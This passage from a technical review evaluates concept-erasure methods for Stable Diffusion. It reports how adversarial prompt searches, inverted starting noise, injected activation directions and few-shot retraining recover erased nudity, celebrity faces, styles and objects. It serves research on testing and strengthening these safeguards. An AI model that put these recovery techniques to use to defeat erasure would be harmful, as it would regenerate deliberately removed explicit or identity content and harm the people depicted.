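Comparing ESD with STEREO is useful because ESD is not hardened against text searches. The next table uses the same two tests, again with the best of the five prompt searches.

| Concept | ESD, best prompt search | ESD, chosen noise | STEREO, best prompt search | STEREO, chosen noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | 98% | 96% | 0% | 94% |
| Elon Musk | 100% | 98% | 0% | 46% |
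| Adam Lambert | 92% | 94% | 0% | 64% |
| Church | 66% | 90% | 10% | 78% |
| Garbage truck | 32% | 74% | 6% | 66% |
| Parachute | 58% | 84% | 6% | 80% |
| Tench | 46% | 64% | 2% | 66% |

Taylor Swift's face is the clearest case. Under ESD, prompts and chosen noise recover it almost equally well. Under STEREO, all five prompt searches and a learned text vector fail completely. Chosen noise still recovers her face in 94% of cases, compared with 100% for the original model.

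Averaged over the seven concepts, recovery by prompt is 67 percentage points lower for STEREO than for ESD, and recovery by chosen noise is 15 points lower. Most of the second difference comes from Musk and Lambert. Xiang and colleagues selected the celebrity pictures with the same face detector they used to score the results, so an intact model should score close to 100% for all three people. STEREO therefore seems to have damaged the model's ability to reproduce two of the faces but hardly affected its ability to reproduce the third. With 50 pictures per person, the gap between 94% and 46% is too wide to be due to chance, and the paper doesn't explain it.

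TINA+ doesn't give the original model's detection rates for objects. Rusanovsky and colleagues' rates of 78% to 96% are a rough benchmark, since both teams built their picture sets in the same way. Against that benchmark, STEREO removed some of the model's ability to draw churches and garbage trucks, and perhaps parachutes and tench, but far less than the prompt searches would suggest.

### How the detector changes the nudity figures

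A recovery rate also depends on what the detector counts as a recovery. TINA+ uses NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts. Measured this way, chosen noise recovered nudity from STEREO in 97.5% of cases, compared with 100% for the original model.

Two months later, in the VisualErase paper, Xiang and colleagues reported that NudeNet often raised false alarms, for example on blurred patches, male torsos, armour and puppets. In one set of 118 cases from a model they had edited, NudeNet flagged 36, but a stricter evaluator flagged none. This evaluator combines NudeNet with two questions to a vision-language model, and counts a picture only if it shows recognisable explicit anatomy.

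| Erasure method | Best prompt search, NudeNet | Best prompt search, stricter | Chosen noise, NudeNet | Chosen noise, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 100% | 70.5% | 100% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 76.1% | 20.0% | 86.4% | 39.0% |
| MACE | 81.7% | 7.7% | 93.2% | 43.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 44.9% |
| SalUn | 15.5% | 0.0% | 73.7% | 47.5% |
| STEREO | 25.4% | 1.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |

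Under the stricter evaluator, STEREO's rate falls from 97.5% to 47.5%, while the original model's rate is 42.4%. Both figures are low because many of the target pictures, which came from the I2P prompts, don't meet the stricter definition, so the drop doesn't show that STEREO removed much of the concept.

The difference between 47.5% and 42.4% is only six pictures out of 118, so it doesn't show that erasure made nudity easier to recover. The original model also had an advantage, because a case counted as a recovery if either the ordinary prompt or the attack produced nudity. The ordinary prompt alone produced nudity in 35.6% of cases with the original model but never with STEREO, so all of STEREO's recoveries came from the chosen noise.

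The choice of detector can also change which method appears strongest. According to NudeNet, SalUn resists chosen noise best, but under the stricter evaluator it ties with STEREO for the highest recovery rate. The contrast between text and noise remains under the stricter evaluator. The best prompt search's recovery rate falls to about 1% or less for AdvUnlearn, SalUn and STEREO, while chosen noise recovers nudity from all three about as often as from the original model.

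The stricter evaluator also makes errors. Xiang and colleagues set its thresholds on 83 labelled pictures, where it raised no false alarms but missed four of the 19 explicit ones. They measured its accuracy on those same pictures, so it probably does worse on new ones. Comparing the edited and original models under the same evaluator is therefore safer than relying on either detector's absolute rates.

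### A separate team's measurement

TINA, TINA+ and VisualErase have the same lead authors, so an independent measurement is valuable. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) at National Taiwan University and Academia Sinica tested ESD, UCE and Receler on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Receler trains a small add-on to the model against adversarial prompts. The researchers tested ten everyday categories, such as "airplane", and used an object detector to check whether each had reappeared.

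| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

Receler was trained to resist adversarial prompts, and they worked no better against it than ordinary ones. Weng and colleagues then used inversion to find starting noises for pictures and regenerated the pictures with an empty prompt. When the edited model itself performed both steps, the erased concept reappeared more than 90% of the time for methods without adversarial training. This confirms TINA's main finding for ESD and UCE with different pictures, a different detector and a different team. The figure excludes methods with adversarial training, so it does not settle how well they withstand chosen noise.

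Weng and colleagues reached this rate with ordinary inversion, whereas Xiang and colleagues needed their correction to get good results with an empty prompt. The results may differ because the studies tested for different things. An airplane is still recognisable in a blurry reconstruction, but a classifier has to pick out a tench from 1,000 categories, many of them other animals, and a painter's style depends on fine detail that inversion errors can easily destroy.

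The same study tested a defence that acts on the latent instead of the words. Partway through denoising, the defence uses the original model's cross-attention to find the region of the latent that corresponds to the erased concept, and replaces that region with fresh noise. The edited model then finishes the picture. This reduced recovery from chosen noise by up to 40% without any retraining. However, the defence is an extra step in the sampling program, so anyone running their own copy of the model can leave it out.

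## Does recovering an image prove that the model still holds the concept?

Every test with chosen noise starts from a picture of the concept and, if it succeeds, ends with a copy of that picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the starting noise has 16,384 numbers, as many as the latent of the finished image, so it could encode the whole picture. A sceptic can therefore argue that any recovered image, such as a church, came from the noise the tester chose and not from the model's knowledge of the concept.

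The mathematics of deterministic sampling gives reason to doubt that recovering an image proves the model still holds the concept. As the steps get smaller, the sampler comes closer to solving a differential equation in which the denoiser's prediction determines how the latent changes. If the prediction varies smoothly enough with the latent, exactly one solution passes through any point, and it can be followed in either direction. Every image then has a starting noise that leads back to it, whatever the denoiser has learned, so if the equation were solved exactly, inversion would recover an image of a church even from a model trained only on images of fish.

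The existence of a starting noise that produces the image doesn't prove that the model still holds the concept. Recovery is informative only if that noise resembles randomly drawn noise, which is why Rusanovsky and colleagues measured how likely their noises were to arise by random sampling. It is hard to tell ordinary noise from noise with a picture hidden in it.

### An untrained network as a control

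Xiang and colleagues tested the objection directly in their TINA+ paper. They took an untrained U-Net with random weights, used it to invert 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift, and regenerated each picture with an empty prompt. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the style or the face.

| Inversion method | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inversion | 48% | 86% |
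| TINA, which corrects inversion errors | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with fresh random noise in place of the early steps | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+, which also checks the latent's energy | 0% | 0% |

An untrained network contains nothing about Van Gogh or Taylor Swift, so every recovery in the table is a false alarm. TINA's correction made the false alarms slightly more common, probably because it reverses the sampler more exactly. With the correction, the rate for Van Gogh was 60%, the same rate TINA+ found in a trained model after ESD had erased the style.

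A network that has learned nothing can still return a picture. Suppose, as an extreme case, that it always predicts zero noise. Each inversion step then multiplies the latent by a number slightly below 1, so the final "starting noise" is just the original picture at about 7% of its strength. Sampling multiplies it back up. A real untrained network doesn't predict exactly zero, but Xiang and colleagues observed a similar collapse, in which the latent shrank during inversion instead of growing to the size of random noise.

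TINA+ therefore monitors the latent's size. It uses the energy ‖zₜ‖², which is the sum of the squares of the latent's 16,384 numbers. Adding noise to the same picture in the ordinary way would give an energy with a known mean mₜ and standard deviation σₜ at each timestep. The score is

rₜ = (‖zₜ‖² − mₜ) / σₜ

which counts how many standard deviations the energy lies above or below the expected value. In the shrinking example, the score ends near −90. TINA+ penalises scores below −10, and this steers the search away from shrunken latents. With the original Stable Diffusion, the penalty stayed inactive because the latents already followed the expected course.

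The two zeros are good evidence that the penalty blocks this shortcut, but weaker evidence that it blocks others, because Xiang and colleagues designed it after seeing how the untrained network gave misleading results. With only 50 pictures per test, a zero could also occur if the actual false-alarm rate were as high as about 6%.

The check also misses a lot, because it measures only the latent's overall size. Sorting the numbers in a random latent from smallest to largest would turn the noise into a smooth gradient without changing its score. A picture's own latent, scaled up to the length of random noise, would pass the check at the last step. Xiang and colleagues deliberately chose a weak condition, because a latent found by inversion need not follow the full Gaussian distribution even in a model that can draw the picture.

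Among earlier inversion results, the control casts the most doubt on those of Weng and colleagues, who reported recovery rates above 90% using ordinary inversion and an empty prompt. The same combination "recovered" Taylor Swift from random weights in 86% of cases. Their models were trained, so inversion may not have used the same shortcut, but the recovery rate alone can't rule it out. The likelihood measure of Rusanovsky and colleagues depends only on the latent's length, so it would have detected a shrunken latent but has the same blind spot as TINA+.

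The first version of TINA had no protection against the shortcut. TINA+ added it, but the results on trained models seem to have changed little. After ESD had erased the tench, TINA recovered it in 70% of cases and TINA+ in 64%, a difference of three pictures in 50.

### A trained network that has never seen the subject

Unlike an erased network, an untrained one has never learned to remove noise, so the two differ in more than the missing concept. A trained denoiser has learned roughly how large the noise is at each timestep, so inversion can produce a latent of about the right size even if the picture shows something new to the model. The latent could then pass the energy check even if the tester, not the model, supplied the picture.

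In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) took a diffusion model trained only on pictures of dogs' faces and left its weights unchanged. Using inversion and deterministic sampling, they accurately reproduced pictures of human faces, churches and galaxies. They also used the starting noises they had already found to search for more, which gave them new pictures of these unseen subjects. Although the study was not about erasure, it shows that finding several distinct noises for a concept, as Rusanovsky and colleagues did in erased models, does not prove that the model learned the concept in training.

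The starting noise vectors for these unfamiliar pictures looked ordinary by simple geometric measures. Two independent samples of high-dimensional random noise are almost exactly at right angles, measured from the origin. The average angle for churches was 89.7 degrees, the same as for dogs. The distances between samples imply that the church vectors were slightly longer than the dog vectors. A check that penalises only vectors that are too short would give no grounds for rejecting the churches if it accepted the dogs.

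But a simple linear classifier could tell the noises apart, distinguishing human faces from dogs with 97% accuracy, churches from dogs with 99%, and galaxies from dogs with 100%. The geometry explains how both findings can be true. The average noise for churches was about 33 units from the average noise for dogs, although some of that distance is sampling error. Random noise has a standard deviation of 1 in any single direction, so a shift of 33 is very large along the line between the two averages. Yet it would lengthen a noise vector of about 440 units by less than half a percent.

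A classifier of this kind could improve the tests on erased models. A researcher could measure how easily it separates the noises for churches from those for ordinary pictures, in both the original and the edited model. If erasure has removed churches from the image prior, their noises should be easier to separate in the edited model than in the original. The comparison is necessary because noises for different subjects may be somewhat separable even in a model that learned all of them.

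Xiang and colleagues plotted the noises that TINA+ had found for four objects in ESD-edited models, using a method that places similar vectors near each other in two dimensions. The noises formed no clear groups, but the activations they produced deep inside the U-Nets separated cleanly into four clusters. Xiang and colleagues read this as consistent with surviving representations of the objects. One would also expect this result if the noises contained the pictures in a form that the plot couldn't reveal, as the dog model's noises did. Any trained denoiser might develop distinct activations as a church or a parachute emerges from its input.

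Adding randomness to the sampling process is a sharper test. When Zhu and colleagues gradually added it back, human faces drawn by the dog model turned into dogs. The noise disturbs the exact path that leads to the supplied picture, and the model then moves towards images to which it assigns high probability. If an edited model still holds the concept of a church, it should often keep drawing a church after this disturbance, though perhaps a different one, whereas a model that can only reproduce a church from a precise set of numbers should lose it.

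Lu and colleagues applied a similar idea when they had edited models finish pictures that the original model had started, since the latent was still mostly noise when the edited model took over. Models edited with UCE and with gradient ascent both received this kind of latent, but the UCE model completed the concept far more often, so the latent alone can't explain UCE's result.

### Supplying an internal direction

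Tests on a model's internal activations can avoid supplying a particular picture. In one such test, SAE-Audit, Shi and colleagues added a direction taken from the original model to the edited model's activations. They tested six erasure methods and 13 concepts.

The method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Shi and colleagues trained these autoencoders only on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. Using paired prompts such as "cat" and "dog", they looked for features that distinguished the two subjects more clearly in the original model than after erasure. For each tested layer, they combined the original values of the selected features into a single direction. They chose the direction's strength on one set of scenes and measured recovery on another.

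The direction counted as recovering a concept only if it passed a significance test and the share of images in which it restored the concept was at least 20 percentage points higher than for random features with the same values. Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the layers, which met this criterion in 22 and 37 of the 67 combinations of erasure method and concept. The totals of 26 out of 28 for objects and nudity, and 14 out of 39 for styles and copyrighted material, use the better result for each combination, which favours recovery. Shi and colleagues call the whole comparison exploratory because they had adjusted parts of the method after seeing test results.

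They also compared several kinds of help on the same 67 combinations, using the more successful way of choosing layers.

| What the tester added to the edited model | Average recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Random features | 2% |
| A direction for a different concept | 4% |
| Different noise during sampling, but no direction | 4% |
| The average difference between prompts, without selecting features | 20% |
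| The direction from selected features | 40% |

The original model drew the concept in 89% of these cases. The first row is zero because Shi and colleagues kept only cases where the erasure had worked. Random and unrelated directions had little effect, so disturbing the edited model arbitrarily was not enough to recover the concept. The result for different sampling noise is hard to compare with that of Lu and colleagues, because it comes from a single image per case and they kept the best of 24 attempts.

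These controls show that the content of the direction matters, which is partly what the sceptic would expect. Shi and colleagues found that the direction can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The choice of features also matters. In a matched comparison on the same model, with cats erased using UCE, features chosen by a score from another method produced a cat in 21 of 48 images, while the features selected for SAE-Audit did so in 8. A low recovery rate may therefore reflect a poorly chosen direction as much as missing knowledge.

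The edited U-Net may still deserve some credit for the result, because the method adds the same vector at every position in the image and at every denoising step. Such a vector can encode "more fur" or "more cat", but it can't specify where the ears go, so the outline has to come from the U-Net, the prompt and the starting noise. This argument is strongest when the result is a whole cat in the right scene. A few outputs showed cat fur but no cat, and in some of the bicycle tests repeated frames replaced the person described in the prompt.

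Shi and colleagues repeated the cat test with everything fixed in advance. The detector found cats in 7 of 48 images made with the direction and in none made with random features. This difference of about 15 percentage points was below the 20 that the study had required for a recovery. People judged the images more favourably than the detector did. In a sample of 20 images for each condition, by three raters' judgments, 10 of the images made with the direction showed both a recognisable cat and the scene in the prompt, compared with one of those made with random features.

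Shi and colleagues don't establish how much information about cats the edited model retains. The edit might only have weakened the cat features, in which case the added direction boosts what remains. The direction might instead bypass the edited part of the network, or supply information that the network assembles into a cat. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Relearning from a few pictures

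Other tests allow the weights to change. A researcher briefly trains the edited model on pictures of the erased concept and checks whether it can draw the concept again. Some argue that if the model relearns quickly, the knowledge must still have been there.

Liu and Zhang did this in *Erased or Dormant?* with ten objects and five painters' styles. One of their two methods reverses ESD's objective, so that training moves the prediction towards the concept instead of away from it. The other is DreamBooth, a standard technique for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures. The table gives the average accuracy for the ten objects, as judged by an image classifier. The original model scored 74.9%.

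| Erasure method | After erasure | After reversed ESD training | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Retraining took less than seven minutes on one graphics card, but both methods supply a lot of information about the concept. The reversed ESD target contains the difference between a model's predictions with and without the concept's prompt. A perfect UCE edit would reduce that difference to zero, and a perfect ESD edit would point it away from the concept. To lead the edited model back to the concept, the target almost certainly has to use predictions from the original model, which can still draw it.

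DreamBooth is poorly suited to testing whether a model still holds a concept, because people use it to teach models new concepts, such as somebody's own dog. Some of the results look more like new learning than recovery of the erased concept. After UCE erased chain saws, DreamBooth raised accuracy on them to 98.5%, above the original model's 77.3%. For Caravaggio's style, it gave an ESD-edited model a CLIP similarity of 0.971, compared with 0.226 for the original model. A score so far above the original can't come from restoring what the model had before, and it suggests overfitting or a problem with the measurement.

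*LURE* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) needed only three pictures to relearn each erased concept. After UCE had erased four kinds of object together, accuracy on them was 0–0.2%. Relearning raised it to 92–100%, close to the original model's 95–100%. After RECE had erased the same objects, relearning raised accuracy to 80–99%.

Some of this success comes from additional parts of the method. LURE uses a separate classifier, trained on real pictures of the concepts, to accept only images that appear to show the right one. Without this filter, accuracy on the tench fell from 69.6% to 36.2%. Plain training on several erased concepts at once did much worse, reaching 9.6% for English springers and 13.2% for the tench, though it reached 69.4% for parachutes. Sun and colleagues attribute the low figures to interference between the concepts. Plain training might be expected to work better if the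 three pictures only restored access to objects the model could still draw.

Sun and colleagues also give a theorem that some change to the weights will restore an erased concept. Such a change always exists, because putting the original weights back would work. The theorem sets no limit on how much the model may have to learn from the new training, so it also applies to a model that no longer holds the concept.

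### When relearning fails

Slow relearning doesn't reliably show that the concept is gone, either. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) trained a small adapter on a few pictures of each erased concept. They calculated a recovery score by dividing the accuracy the model regained by the accuracy it had lost through erasure. A score of 100% means the model draws the concept as often as it did before erasure, and 0% means the training made no difference.

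| Erasure method | Parachute | Church | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 91.7% | 75.0% | 48.2% |
| SalUn | 84.8% | 62.2% | 51.0% |
| ESD | 80.9% | 72.1% | 49.0% |
| SPM | 64.9% | 75.0% | 20.8% |
| EraseDiff | 52.1% | 51.1% | 17.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 4.1% | 18.0% | 8.0% |
| ScissorHands | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Polowczyk and colleagues divide erasure methods into those that cause short-term forgetting, where the concept returns quickly, and those that cause long-term forgetting. They place AdvUnlearn in the long-term group and suggest that the model has to relearn the concept's features. That can't be right if they mean the denoiser's features, because AdvUnlearn's default version changes only the text encoder, so the denoiser can still draw a parachute as well as before.

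More likely, the adapter had trouble relinking the word "parachute" to the image. Adapters of this kind usually sit in the denoiser, where they would receive the altered vectors that AdvUnlearn's encoder produces for the word. They would have to learn to draw parachutes from vectors that now resemble those for other things. AdvUnlearn's low score would then measure how hard it is to reconnect the word, even though the model's ability to draw parachutes is intact.

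*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar case. After erasure with ESD-u, golf balls returned with fine-tuning on only 50 images, and Van Gogh's style returned later. The style did not return after erasure with ESD-x. The paper's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights as ESD-u, whereas ESD-x changes only cross-attention. ESD-x leaves all the visual layers untouched, so here too the model that failed to relearn was the one whose visual layers had changed less.

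The results for ScissorHands are harder to interpret. Relearning didn't bring back its parachutes at all, but TINA+ recovered them from chosen noise in 90% of cases. The rate for AdvUnlearn was 88%, as expected from an intact denoiser, but ScissorHands changes the U-Net itself. The published tests fit two explanations. The model may still be able to draw parachutes, and relearning may have failed only to restore the link between the prompt and that ability. Or the chosen noise may have supplied the parachute, as it supplied the churches drawn by the dog model.

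### Recall or new learning?

Polowczyk and colleagues tried to separate recall from new learning. They took models that had lost nudity, trained them on nude pictures of men only, and tested them on pictures of women, then did the reverse. A detector counted exposed body parts in 100 images. The table gives the total for the two body-part categories specific to the sex being tested, which the training pictures did not show.

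| Erasure method | Trained on | Tested on | After erasure | After relearning | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Men | Women | 44 | 207 | 202 |
| ESD | Women | Men | 23 | 139 | 114 |
| UCE | Men | Women | 102 | 230 | 202 |
| UCE | Women | Men | 33 | 85 | 114 |

In three of the four cases, the count returned to the original level or higher. Pictures of men could hardly have taught the model anatomy that they didn't contain, so most of that detail had probably survived erasure. This is the best evidence of retention among the relearning studies, but it has two weaknesses. The detector is NudeNet, which often raised false alarms in the VisualErase study, including on male torsos. The erasure was also incomplete to begin with, especially for UCE, which left half the detections in pictures of women.

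The same logic would work for other concepts. A researcher could retrain an edited model on stone churches and test whether it can also draw wooden ones again, or retrain it on Van Gogh's portraits and test it on his landscapes. The researcher would still need to compare the result with that of a model that had never learned the concept, because models can generalise from a few examples to things they have not seen.

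A model can learn an artist's style from a few examples even if its original training included no paintings. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes a text-to-image model trained only on photographs. After a small adapter had learned from a few examples of an artist's work, the model imitated the style about as well as leading models trained on huge collections that included art, according to both user studies and automatic tests. So when an edited model quickly relearns Van Gogh's style from a similar number of pictures, the speed alone is not evidence that it had kept any of it.

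### The missing control

Researchers need a control model that was trained without the concept but is otherwise the same as the model under test. No published study appears to have run a recovery test on both an erased model and such a control. The photograph-only model is close to such a control for relearning, and the dog model is close for inversion, but neither study compares its model with an erased one. For learned text vectors, the nearest equivalent is the small model that Pham and colleagues trained without one digit, on which textual inversion worked much worse. This result makes their recoveries more convincing than those from chosen noise, at least for concepts as distinctive as a digit.

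A proper experiment would train two models on the same data, except that one would see no churches. The researcher would then erase churches from a copy of the other model and run the same test on the original, the erased copy and the model that never saw a church. The three recovery rates together would be much easier to interpret than a single rate from an erased model.

| Recovery rates | Interpretation |
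|---|---|
| Original and erased models both high, never-trained model low | The erased model kept the concept |
| Original model high, erased and never-trained models both low | Erasure removed what the test measures |
| All three high | The test supplies the concept, or the models can easily infer it |
| Erased model between the other two | The erased model kept part of the concept |

A relearning test is useful when it compares how much training the erased model needs with how much a model never trained on the concept needs. If the erased model reaches a given accuracy with three pictures and the other model needs 30, the difference measures how much the erased model kept. If both need the same number, the result shows only that the concept is easy to learn.

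The main obstacle is removing the concept from the training data. Filtering explicit images out of the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 only partly worked. Churches would be harder to remove, because they appear in the background of many city views whose captions don't mention them. A smaller model and a carefully labelled dataset would make the experiment practical, but researchers would have to show that the result also holds for a model as large as Stable Diffusion.

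## Does it matter more which weights are changed or which prompts they are trained on?

Until someone trains such a control model, researchers can test the explanation by changing how they erase a concept and measuring whether it still comes back. A text-keyed method could leave the image prior in place because it changes the wrong weights or trains them on the wrong prompts. If the weights matter most, retraining the visual layers should remove a concept even when every training prompt names it. If the prompts matter most, training on the empty prompt should remove it even when only cross-attention changes.

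### Retraining the visual layers

ESD comes close to isolating the effect of which weights are changed, because both of its variants train on the concept's prompt. ESD-x trains the cross-attention weights, while ESD-u trains all the others. ESD-u drew the erased object less often than ESD-x when finishing pictures that the original model had started.

SAE-Audit, which adds a direction from the original model to the edited model's activations, gave a similar result. On average, Shi and colleagues recovered the erased concept in 49% of images after ESD-x and 28% after ESD-u. ESD-u had the lower rate for 11 of the 13 concepts and the same rate for the other two. The rates for ESD-x and ESD-u were 74% and 10% for cats, 69% and 18% for fire hydrants, and 71% and 48% for nudity.

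The choice of weights makes some difference. Part of that difference may come from the test, since ESD-u changes the layers that process the added direction, and a direction taken from the original model may fit the changed layers less well. Retraining the visual layers didn't remove every concept. After ESD-u, adding the direction still restored bicycles in every image and trucks in 79% of images.

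SalUn and ScissorHands retrain the U-Net weights that seem most important for the concept. Xiang and colleagues tested both with TINA+, which uses chosen noise and an empty prompt. They recovered churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench in 72% to 90% of cases from SalUn and 80% to 90% from ScissorHands, compared with 64% to 90% from ESD. Some of these pictures may have come from the chosen noise, but if retraining important U-Net weights were enough to erase a concept, the rates should have been lower than ESD's.

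### Training on pairs of pictures

VisualErase allows a more direct comparison, because Xiang and colleagues varied the prompts and the weights separately. The method needs pairs of pictures, a source picture that shows the concept and an edited copy that doesn't. For Van Gogh, they started with 100 pictures in his style and used an image editor to redraw each one as ten realistic scenes with the same layout. For Taylor Swift, they replaced her face with an invented one in 50 pictures. For nudity, they added clothing to 109 pictures.

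Training adds noise to the source picture's latent and teaches the denoiser to remove it as if the edited copy lay underneath. Write z_src for the source latent and z_ref for the latent of the edited copy. The usual noising formula turns z_src into a noisy latent zₜ, and the target for the noise prediction is

target = (zₜ − √aₜ · z_ref) / √(1 − aₜ).

If the denoiser predicts exactly this, its estimate of the clean latent is z_ref. Substituting the noising formula for zₜ gives

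target = ε + √(aₜ / (1 − aₜ)) · (z_src − z_ref).

The target is therefore the true noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two pictures, so the denoiser learns to treat the brushwork as noise. Where the pictures match, the target is the same as in ordinary training. The multiplier is about 0.07 near pure noise, 1 when aₜ is 0.5, and about 10 when aₜ is 0.99. Because the loss squares the error, it gives the most weight to nearly finished pictures.

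VisualErase can train the denoiser on this target with the source picture's prompt, the empty prompt, or both. Unlike ESD, it can therefore train the unconditional prediction directly.

### Changing the prompts

In the first comparison, Xiang and colleagues varied only the terms in the loss. They used the same Van Gogh pictures each time and trained the same 93.5 million weights, which make up all the self-attention and cross-attention projections. They then ran TINA+ on 50 pictures.

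| Prompts used in training | Van Gogh recovered from chosen noise | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure (original model) | 76% | 14.0 |
| Source prompt only | 66% | 16.0 |
| Empty prompt only | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, with a term that protects other images | 0% | 14.7 |

Training on the source prompt alone removed little or nothing that the test could detect. The drop from 76% to 66% is five pictures out of 50, which could be chance. This version was trained on pictures of the concept and changed self-attention as well as cross-attention, yet its recovery rate was close to ESD's 60%. So neither training on pictures nor changing visual layers explains VisualErase's success.

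The result also measures how much training under one prompt carries over to another. In this experiment, training the model to turn a half-formed Van Gogh into a photograph under one prompt carried over very little to the empty prompt, although in principle it could have carried over to all prompts.

### Changing the weights

The second comparison kept the full loss, with both prompts and the protective term, and varied which weights were changed. The table also shows the recovery rate for UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack that searches for a prompt.

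| Weights trained | Number (millions) | Recovered by prompt search | Recovered from chosen noise | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention, keys and values only | 19.2 | 2% | 46% | 21.1 |
| Cross-attention, all | 44.0 | 0% | 2% | 17.4 |
| Self-attention | 49.6 | 6% | 0% | 14.2 |
| All attention | 93.5 | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |
| Everything outside cross-attention | 815.4 | 2% | 0% | 14.5 |
| All linear and convolutional weights | 859.3 | 0% | 0% | 14.4 |

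Training all of cross-attention reduced recovery from 76% to 2%, which is one more picture than when self-attention was trained. An edit to cross-attention can therefore reach the visual pathway.

With an empty prompt, a cross-attention layer's 77 keys and values are the same for every picture, but its queries still come from the image, so its output at each position depends on what the picture looks like there. Training can therefore make the layer detect swirling brushwork and add features that counteract it, without any text that mentions Van Gogh.

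Training only the keys and values leaves the queries unchanged, which may be why it removed only part of the style. It also gave the highest FID in the table, probably because every caption passes through the same matrices, so a change large enough to alter the response to an empty prompt also distorts the responses to other prompts.

For Van Gogh, the choice of training prompts mattered more than which weights were changed. Training on the empty prompt as well as the source prompt lowered recovery from 66% to 0%, while every choice of weights except keys and values alone gave 0% or 2%. UCE and similar methods probably leave the image prior in place mainly because their formulas specify a change only at the concept's text vectors, though the limited effect of changing keys and values also contributes.

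Xiang and colleagues didn't train only the visual layers on the source prompt alone, so their two comparisons can't show whether the choice of layers matters more without the empty prompt. The ESD results suggest that it does.

The choice of weights also seems to matter more for nudity. With the full loss, nudity was still recoverable in 8 of 118 cases after training all attention weights, but in only one after training everything outside cross-attention. Xiang and colleagues suggest that nudity varies too much in pose and composition for the attention layers alone to cover it. They didn't test cross-attention by itself, and they compared the training prompts only on Van Gogh.

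### Has the ability gone?

VisualErase trains the model with an empty prompt, which is also what TINA+ uses to test it. This training might only teach the model to avoid Van Gogh's style when there is no prompt, and leave it able to paint like him when the prompt is about something else.

The prompt searches are some evidence that the erasure isn't tied to the prompts used in training, since they try many different texts and still recover nothing from the all-attention version. But they start from random noise, which contains no trace of a Van Gogh. A stronger test would give the model a half-finished Van Gogh and an unrelated caption, such as one about a harbour. If the model finished the picture in his style, the erasure would be tied to the training prompts.

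A recovery rate of 0% also doesn't prove that no suitable starting noise exists, since exact inversion would find one for any picture. VisualErase makes the prediction change sharply around nearly finished pictures of the concept, which could make inversion too inaccurate for the search to succeed. Testing whether the model can finish half-made pictures doesn't require inversion, so it would avoid this problem too.

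The results for other concepts are promising but less complete. Recovery of Taylor Swift's face from chosen noise fell to 6%, compared with 94% for STEREO. Recovery of nudity fell to 0% under the stricter evaluator, but NudeNet still flagged 19.5% of cases. Some pictures showed a blur over the body instead of clothing, although everyone in the training copies was dressed. Xiang and colleagues reported no recovery rate for objects. They tried the tench but gave only example pictures, because their classifier often mislabeled other fish and fishing scenes as tench.

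No outside team appears to have tested VisualErase since its release in October 2026, so the evidence comes from its own developers, who also built TINA+. Weng and colleagues published their independent benchmark ten months before that release. VisualErase was trained on 50 pictures of Taylor Swift and 109 nude pictures, and tested on 50 and 118. Any overlap between the training and test pictures would make the erasure look more general than it is, so a new test should use pictures that had no part in training.

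### The cost of changing the unconditional prediction

Changing the unconditional prediction affects far more than unprompted pictures, because classifier-free guidance uses it for almost every image. Collecting the terms in the guidance formula gives

ε̃ = (1 − s) · ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅) + s · ε̂(zₜ, t, c).

At the usual guidance scale of 7.5, the unconditional prediction has a weight of −6.5 and the prompted one a weight of 7.5. If training introduces an error δ into the unconditional prediction only, the combined prediction shifts by −6.5δ, compared with just δ if the same error enters both. This may be why training on the empty prompt alone damaged other images more than training on both prompts (FID 25.3 versus 22.0).

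Guidance gives the unconditional prediction a negative weight, so training that moves only this prediction away from Van Gogh could make the prompt "Van Gogh" produce an even stronger Van Gogh style. The difference between the unconditional prediction and the prediction for "Van Gogh" grows, and guidance amplifies it. Training on the source prompt as well prevents this.

An experiment in *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* isolates the effect of the unconditional prediction on ordinary images. The model, Versatile Diffusion, was fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion and makes variations of an input picture. Replacing its unconditional prediction with that of Stable Diffusion 1.4, while leaving its weights and conditional predictions unchanged, improved its FID from 8.38 to 6.68.

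VisualErase limits the damage with a retention term. Training also adds noise to the edited copies and penalises the model if its predictions for them differ from those of a frozen original. It uses the picture's prompt half the time and the empty prompt otherwise. This lowered the FID from 22.0 to 14.7, close to the original's 14.0, without reducing resistance to TINA+.

For Van Gogh, however, the edited copies are realistic scenes, and the FID test uses captions of everyday photographs. The copies therefore don't protect other painters' styles, and the test doesn't measure damage to them. A model that turned all expressive brushwork into photographs could still score well on FID. ESD-u weakened other painters' styles when it erased Van Gogh's, so it would be useful to check whether they survive here.

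A method can also do more damage to other images and still erase less of the concept. SalUn's nudity edit raised the FID to 31.1, yet under the stricter evaluator, chosen noise still recovered nudity about as often as it did from the original model. VisualErase's nudity version, which also uses gradients to choose which weights to train (a tenth of those outside cross-attention), had an FID of 15.5 and a recovery rate of 0%. The two methods differ in their training pictures and losses as well as their prompts, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the empty prompt.

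### Other methods that train on pictures

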